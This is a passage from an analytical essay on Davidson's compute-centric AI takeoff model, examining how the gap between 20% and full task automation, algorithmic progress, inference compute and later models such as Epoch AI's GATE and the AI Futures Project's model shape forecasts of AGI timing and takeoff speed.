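| Case | Gap (OOMs) | Speed (OOMs a year) | Takeoff time (years) | Takeoff time at 1.3 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | About 3 | 2.7 |
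| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 | 6.2 |

Modeled takeoff time varies by a factor of 32 between the extreme cases, from six months to 16 years. The gap accounts for a factor of 8 and the speed of progress for the other factor of 4. At Davidson's median speed, takeoff would last between about ten months and six years, depending on where in his range the gap lies. The six-month and 16-year cases also require unusually fast or slow progress.

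Epoch AI describes the published parameter-importance analysis as "superficial". The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* explains that varying one parameter while leaving the rest at their defaults shows how much that parameter matters only near those defaults, and it may matter much more or less elsewhere. The toy model shows how this could happen with the gap. When there is 1 OOM of room in the chip share, shrinking the gap from 4 OOMs to 2 cuts the crossing time by two thirds, from 7.5 years to 2.5. With no room left, the same change cuts it by half, from 10 years to 5.

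The reviewer suggests averaging each parameter's effect over many values of the others, and doing the same for pairs of parameters. Another suggestion is to calculate how strongly each parameter correlates with takeoff time across the Monte Carlo runs. Unlike the averages, the gap's correlation would partly reflect the effects of parameters that tend to move with it, such as the AGI requirement. The gap's second-place ranking is therefore good evidence that it has a large effect on takeoff time, but doesn't measure that effect precisely.

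Epoch AI's website has a "playground" where readers can change the gap or any other parameter and see the simulated path of software, hardware and GDP.

### A wider gap brings AGI sooner

In the model, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, as long as the AGI training requirement stays the same. If AGI takes 1e36 FLOP, a gap of 2 OOMs puts the 20% mark at 1e34 and a gap of 6 OOMs puts it at 1e30. With the wider gap, AI starts doing useful work much earlier, so it attracts investment and speeds up research for longer, and the world reaches 1e36 sooner. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* found this counter-intuitive and recommended pointing it out wherever it comes up.

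This help from weaker AI is the main reason the model's dates for AGI are earlier than those in Bio Anchors. With an AGI requirement of about 1e36 FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, Davidson gets 2044 for the year when AI could readily automate nearly all cognitive work. Bio Anchors gives 2050 for transformative AI, which is a lower bar. With 1e39 FLOP and a gap of 6 OOMs, the dates are 2050 and 2062. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to the work of AI systems that fall short of AGI, and warns that the result is very sensitive to the gap. He thinks an AGI date later than 2060 would probably require both a very high compute requirement and a narrow gap.

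The trade-off depends on holding the upper end of the gap fixed. Someone surer about the 20% mark could fix that instead, and a wider gap would then mean that AGI needs more compute and arrives later. Davidson mostly uses the AGI requirement to limit the gap, but in his strongest case for a slow takeoff he mentions that people may need to do the reverse and use evidence about the gap to raise their estimate of the requirement. His redrawing rule in the Monte Carlo analysis never changes the AGI requirement. If he had let the requirement rise as well, the median gap would probably have fallen by less and takeoff would have been slower.

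### The pace of software progress

The results also depend on how quickly software improves, because better algorithms shorten the time needed to cross the gap without changing its size. Davidson assumes that the efficiency of algorithms for training AGI doubled every 2.5 years before the wake-up, which he calls conservative. Most of the measurements he had showed a doubling every one to two years.

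The *Takeoff speeds report* explains the choice. An OpenAI analysis found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, halved every 16 months. Combined with an estimate that spending on such research grew about 20% a year, this implies that efficiency doubles 2.5 times for each doubling of cumulative spending. Davidson halves this to 1.25, following Cotra, who argued that researchers get quick feedback on an image benchmark and would be worse at reducing the compute needed for something nobody has ever done. He adds that people may tend to measure progress in the areas where it is fastest. But some new algorithms save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so progress towards AGI could be faster than the benchmarks suggest.

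Newer estimates are further from his assumption. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, cite Epoch AI's estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew by about 0.4 OOMs a year over the previous decade, doubling every nine months. By early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, efficiency doubles in under eight months, roughly four times as fast as Davidson assumed.

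Cotra's argument could still apply, because these are improvements on what AI can already do. If software has improved faster only because research spending grew faster than Davidson expected, the rapid improvement would last only as long as that spending growth did. But if each dollar of research achieves more than he assumed, the feedback loop is also stronger, and AI that takes over research will speed up progress by more than the model predicts.

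Davidson estimates that a less cautious assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years and also shorten takeoff, though he doesn't say by how much. The toy model gives a rough estimate. After the chip share reaches its ceiling, growth continues at 0.4 OOMs a year, of which software contributes about 0.13. If algorithms tripled in efficiency every year, software would contribute 0.48 OOMs and the total would be about 0.75. Crossing a gap of 4 OOMs would then take about 4 years instead of 7.5, the same saving as shrinking the gap to 2.6 OOMs.

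## Whether one number on a compute scale can describe automation

In the Full Takeoff Model, the gap affects how long it takes AI to go from 20% of tasks to 100%. It also fixes the lower part of the automation curve, and so determines how soon AI becomes useful enough to attract heavy investment. Davidson estimated only two points on that curve, which in his best-guess scenario are 20% of tasks at 1e32 FLOP and 100% at 1e36.

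### Drawing the curve

The model's code places six points at fixed distances below the AGI requirement and joins them with straight lines on a logarithmic scale:

compute for a given share of tasks = AGI requirement ÷ gap^k

Here the gap is a ratio, so a gap of 4 OOMs is 10,000, and *k* is the distance in the second column below. The value in the 6% row, where investment takes off, is a linear interpolation between two of the model's points.

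| Share of tasks | Distance below AGI, in gaps (*k*) | Best guess: AGI at 1e36, gap of 4 OOMs | Harder final tasks: AGI at 1e39, gap of 7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1e36 | 1e39 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 5e33 | 1e35 |
| 20% | 1 | 1e32 | 1e32 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 1.4e31 | 3e30 |
| 6% (wake-up) | 1.33 | 5e30 | 5e29 |
| 5% | 1.36 | 4e30 | 3e29 |
| 0% | 1.5 | 1e30 | 3e28 |

In the best-guess scenario, AI can do none of the tasks at 1e30 FLOP, about 9% at 1e31 and about 38% at 1e33. Davidson wanted each order of magnitude (OOM) of compute to add more tasks than the one before, because recent OOMs seemed to have added very few. The curve follows this pattern until it passes 50%, after which each OOM adds about 22 percentage points.

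Davidson's model makes the stretch from roughly 1% to 20% of tasks half as wide as the gap, though his best guess in the *Takeoff speeds report* is that it is about as wide as the gap, or wider. He shortened it because a wide lower stretch would often contradict what AI could do in 2022. Suppose AGI needs 1e30 FLOP and the gap and the lower stretch each span 4 orders of magnitude. AI would then reach 1% of tasks at about 1e22 FLOP. The largest training run had already used 3e24 FLOP, so AI should have been able to do far more than 1% of tasks and add far more than $500 billion a year to GDP.

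Halving the stretch reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, even in Davidson's own example. The curve then starts at 1e24 FLOP, and AI trained with 3e24 FLOP could still do about 4% of tasks. Davidson also concludes that the real gap is probably smaller than the widest one the model allows.

If the lower stretch were as wide as the gap in the best-guess scenario, the wake-up would come at about 2e29 FLOP instead of 5e30. Davidson accepts that other curves would change his results somewhat and suggests trying a log-normal distribution, but he suspects that the size of the gap matters much more than the curve's exact shape.

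### Harder final tasks and an earlier boom

A critic who read the code found that new evidence can shift the curve in strange ways. Suppose we learn that the hardest tasks need a great deal of reinforcement learning, so AGI takes 1e39 FLOP instead of 1e36. We have learned nothing about easier tasks, so we still think AI can do 20% of all tasks at 1e32. Entering this in the model means widening the gap from 4 OOMs to 7. But the gap also determines every point below 20%, so the 6% mark falls from 5e30 FLOP to 5e29. As a result, investors in the model wake up to AI's potential about two and a half years earlier, even though the new evidence was only that the hardest tasks are harder than we thought.

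The 6% mark equals the 20% mark divided by gap^0.33, so for a given 20% mark, each order of magnitude (OOM) added to the gap lowers the 6% mark by a third of an OOM. A wider gap can therefore lower the 6% mark even when the 20% mark rises. For example, if the compute required for AGI rises from 3e29 to 1e33 FLOP and the gap widens from 2 to 5 OOMs, the 20% mark rises from 3e27 to 1e28 FLOP, but the 6% mark falls from about 7e26 to 2e26.

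The same thing happens in reverse. Suppose AI reaches 20% of tasks at 1e32 FLOP, and then a trick lets it do the rest with hardly any more compute. The gap is close to zero, so all the points on the curve bunch together near 1e32. In the model, the wake-up comes three years later, even though the trick doesn't affect how hard the first 6% of tasks are.

The critic rewrote the code so that the points below 20% depend only on the 20% mark. For example, automating 10% of tasks always takes about 14% of the compute needed to automate 20%. With this change, takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6 in the case with harder final tasks. In the clever-trick case, takeoff still lasts less than a year, but AGI arrives 3.4 years earlier than in the best-guess scenario, compared with only a little over one year earlier under the original curve.

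Davidson replies that the two parts of the curve should be related. If tasks are bunched together above 20%, we should expect them, other things being equal, to be more bunched together below it. That is reasonable when the evidence is about how uneven AI's abilities are in general, but it doesn't help when the evidence concerns only the hardest tasks. The critic's version has the opposite fault of ignoring the connection.

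The objection also weakens the finding that a wider gap brings AGI sooner. When the AGI requirement stays fixed, each OOM added to the gap lowers the 6% mark by 1.33 OOMs. One OOM of this comes from the intended drop in the 20% mark, and the other 0.33 comes from stretching the curve below it.

### The gap as a fraction of the distance left

Epoch AI later built another model of AI and the economy, *GATE* (2025), which borrows Davidson's gap but sets it as a fraction:

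gap fraction = OOMs from 20% to full automation ÷ OOMs from today's largest training run to full automation

Epoch AI expresses the gap as a fraction of the orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute that remain between today's largest run and full automation. A fraction of 0 means that only AGI can automate anything new, while 1 means that automation rises steadily from today's training runs onwards. Epoch AI gives the central value as 0.52 in one place and 0.55 in another, with a range of 0.4 to 0.8, and calls its evidence weak. It reasons that AI might begin substantial automation within a decade, and that a decade of growth adds about 5 OOMs of training compute. It puts the largest run at the beginning of 2025 at 5e25 FLOP, so substantial automation would begin at about 1e30.5. Full automation takes 1e36.5, so the gap makes up about 6 of the remaining 11 OOMs.

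A gap of 6 OOMs is wider than Davidson's 4, though the units differ slightly because *GATE* counts effective compute from 2025 algorithms. It is harder to compare the gaps as fractions of the distance from current AI to AGI. If today's AI were at the 1% point of Davidson's curve, that distance would be one and a half gaps, and the fraction would be about two thirds. But in his best-guess scenario, the largest run of 2022 was 11.5 OOMs short of AGI and had not reached the start of the curve, so the fraction is 4 ÷ 11.5, or 0.35, just below Epoch AI's range.

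Expressing the gap as a fraction of the distance from existing AI to full automation keeps the 20% mark from falling below existing AI, however much compute AGI needs. Davidson had to redraw his inputs to handle this problem. With a fraction of 0.55, the gap is about 4 OOMs if full automation takes 1e33 FLOP and about 8 if it takes 1e41. But the fraction changes as AI advances. A gap of 6 OOMs is 55% of the distance when 11 OOMs remain and 67% when 9 remain, so the estimate needs regular updating.

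*GATE* also has a simpler curve, which starts with 10% of tasks already automated and adds the same share with every OOM, about 15 percentage points at the default settings. The 10% is compatible with Davidson's view that the AI of 2022 could do less than 1%, because he counts only the work that people were still doing in 2020. Epoch AI bases its figure partly on how much the world spends on computing and partly on a study of automation between 1987 and 2017, so it includes work that ordinary computers and machines took over long ago.

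### What a scale of training compute leaves out

A trained model can perform better if it uses more compute while running. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 generate many intermediate steps before they answer. Two systems with the same training compute can therefore have quite different abilities, depending on how much compute each uses to answer.

Davidson guessed that extra running compute could replace 1 to 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* calculated a limit of about 3 OOMs and considered it a serious problem that the draft model's default settings left out this trade-off. The published model includes it. Epoch AI assumes that 2 OOMs of running compute can replace 1 OOM of training compute, up to 5 OOMs of running compute for 2.5 OOMs of training compute. Those 2.5 OOMs are more than half of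 Davidson's gap.

But thinking for longer takes more compute, which limits how much work AI can take over. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 1e28 FLOP a year available for running AI at the start of 2025, and that the hardest tasks need 1e24 FLOP a year for each human worker replaced. If AI could do those tasks, there would be enough compute to replace 10,000 workers. If its training fell short by 2.5 orders of magnitude, it would need 100,000 times as much compute to run, and the world wouldn't have enough to replace one worker. Longer thinking can therefore let AI do a task years before it can do that task on a large scale.

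The scale leaves out data and training environments, a limitation Epoch AI also acknowledges in its own model. The critic who examined Davidson's curve describes a case where the first tasks are easy to automate but later ones lack good training data. Investors might then lose interest, and takeoff could be slow even though AGI needed relatively little compute. Davidson's model can't produce this outcome directly, because more effective compute always lets AI do more tasks until it can do them all. A user could imitate the delay by raising the compute requirement for AGI, but that would wrongly imply that enough chips could solve the problem.

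New methods are another problem for a single compute scale. The reviewer, writing before reasoning models appeared, thought that measures of algorithmic efficiency couldn't capture qualitative advances such as chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning. Those measures track how much less compute it takes to reach an old result. The reviewer thought a few more advances like chain-of-thought might take AI "over the finish line" within years, in which case the 4 OOMs would be a poor guide to how long AI takes to go from 20% of tasks to all of them.

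Better algorithms might also change the width of the gap in physical compute. Davidson assumes that they reduce the compute needed for every task by the same factor, which would leave the gap unchanged. The reviewer cites experiments comparing transformers, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale: the compute an LSTM needed to match a transformer rose as the 1.18th power of the transformer's compute. A gap of 4 OOMs for LSTMs would then be 4 ÷ 1.18, or 3.4 OOMs, for transformers. Three improvements of this kind would shrink it to about 2.4 OOMs. This evidence comes from one change of design, and nobody knows whether future changes will have the same effect.

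A percentage of tasks also doesn't show the order in which AI learns them. The reviewer expected AI research to be a candidate for early automation, because much of it is coding, computers can often check whether code works, and benchmarks make progress easy to measure. Davidson acknowledges that automating one task can make related tasks easier to automate by standardising the workflow. He thinks including this in the model would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. A very fast takeoff would require AI to do the hardest tasks before anyone had automated the related ones, while a very slow one would speed up as each round of automation made the next easier.

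New tasks are harder to fit on the scale. Davidson treats them as new uses of tasks that AI can't yet do, and makes sure that the AGI requirement covers them. But then the requirement depends on which tasks exist when AGI arrives, and therefore on how long takeoff lasts, which the model is supposed to calculate. He admits that this objection makes the percentage less meaningful to him. Even so, he knows of no better way to represent gradual improvement, and says a sceptic can treat the percentage as an arbitrary one-dimensional scale.

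### Checking the curve against events

The reviewer suggested testing the model by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with what happened over the next ten years, or by finding its earliest surprising predictions. Events since 2023 allow a rough version of the second test.

Epoch AI's estimates imply that effective training compute was growing about twelvefold a year by early 2025. Physical compute was growing four- or fivefold a year, and better algorithms accounted for the rest. Davidson's model had assumed growth of about 2.5-fold a year before the wake-up. A forecaster who updated the model in 2025 put the leading systems of late 2024 at about 1e27 effective FLOP, measured relative to 2022 algorithms, as in the online playground. Two more years of twelvefold growth would bring the largest training runs to about 1.4e29.

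Davidson's best-guess curve starts at 1e30, so it implies that AI at that level can't readily do any cognitive tasks. That is clearly too pessimistic. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (November 2026), the economist Gan reported using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the paper's algebra, write its simulation code and edit the draft. Gan directed the work and checked all of it, so Claude didn't replace the economist, but it did parts of a well-paid job.

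The 2025 update guessed that late-2024 systems could do between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research and development, with a central estimate of 2.5%. If AI could do 2.5% of all tasks at 1e27 FLOP, and the gap were still 4 OOMs, AGI would need about 5e32 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times less than Davidson's median. That figure is probably too low, because AI research is unusually well suited to AI. The calculation still suggests that the whole curve belongs lower on the compute scale, which is a separate question from whether the gap is the right width.

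Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had given Davidson feedback on the report, tried much lower numbers in the playground in 2023, setting the AGI requirement at 3e29 FLOP and the gap at 2 OOMs. He also suggested doubling the returns to software research. In his run, AI automated 4% of AI research and development tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress exploded in mid-2028. The 2024 result lies within the later estimate of 1% to 10%, whereas Davidson's best-guess scenario had AI doing almost nothing by then. The 2026 result is harder to check because laboratories don't routinely measure pay-weighted shares of research tasks. Kokotajlo also chose his inputs to match a forecast he had written about two years earlier, so the dates don't independently support that forecast.

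A training run of 1.4e29 FLOP produces AI that can do 0% of tasks under Davidson's inputs and about 85% under Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's run of the model reached only 32% in 2026, partly because effective compute grew more slowly in the model than in reality. We can therefore infer little about automation from a compute estimate until someone has measured what AI can do at one or more points along the curve.

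Davidson's anchor was AI revenue, which he put at no more than $100 billion a year, well short of the $500 billion that would mark 1% of tasks. But revenue measures what customers pay for the AI they use, while the curve describes what AI could readily do. If AI can do 1% of the work of a researcher who earns $500,000 a year, that work is worth $5,000 a year, but competing sellers may charge far less for it. Many organisations will also take longer than a year to adopt AI. Revenue can therefore stay well below $500 billion after AI passes the 1% mark. It could also pass $500 billion before AI reaches that mark if people buy AI services that they never paid workers to provide.

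Spending on chips has the opposite bias, because companies buy them in the hope of future revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the major AI firms spent about $200 billion on compute in 2024, twice the top of Davidson's range for revenue. Neither revenue nor spending shows precisely where AI is on the curve. This imprecision also affects the curve's shape, because Davidson shortened the lower stretch to fit an estimate he had based on revenue.

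### Later models start from AI research

In his later work at Forethought, Davidson starts from AI that can fully automate AI research and development, and asks how quickly software would improve from there. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo, made a similar choice. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding. The model then follows the automation of "research taste", or judgment about which research to pursue, and then the path to superintelligence.

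These starting points are closer to the cause of a fast takeoff. As Gan explains, much of AI research is software engineering, so an AI that automates software engineering speeds up work on its successors. An AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks might have much more effect if those tasks included nearly all of AI research than if they were mostly in customer service and accounting. Checking whether a laboratory still needs human programmers is also easier than estimating AI's share of all paid cognitive work.

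The *Takeoff speeds report* itself gives another reason to look beyond general automation. If AI could become dangerous while excelling at a few tasks and failing at most others, its effect on the wider economy would be a poor warning of the danger. Davidson considers such a narrow but dangerous AI unlikely. He thinks an AI would have to master nearly all the tasks in at least one broad area, such as AI research, hacking or strategy, before it could take power, and guesses that it could then do more than 70% of cognitive tasks overall.

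The AI Futures Project estimates that going from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take 1.5 years at full speed. This period starts and ends at different points from Davidson's three-year takeoff, so the estimate isn't a revision of his. His takeoff ends at a lower standard, when AI matches human professionals.

Gan uses a simple model of this period in which capability runs from 0 to 1, with no compute requirement attached to either end. Over the 18 months, physical compute grows eightfold, or 0.9 orders of magnitude, which makes research about 2.8 times as fast. Improvement in the AI doing the research speeds it up by a further factor of ten. Gan chose these numbers to fit the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than estimating them from data, but they show why the later models depend less on the width of a compute gap and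 more on how much AI contributes to its own improvement.
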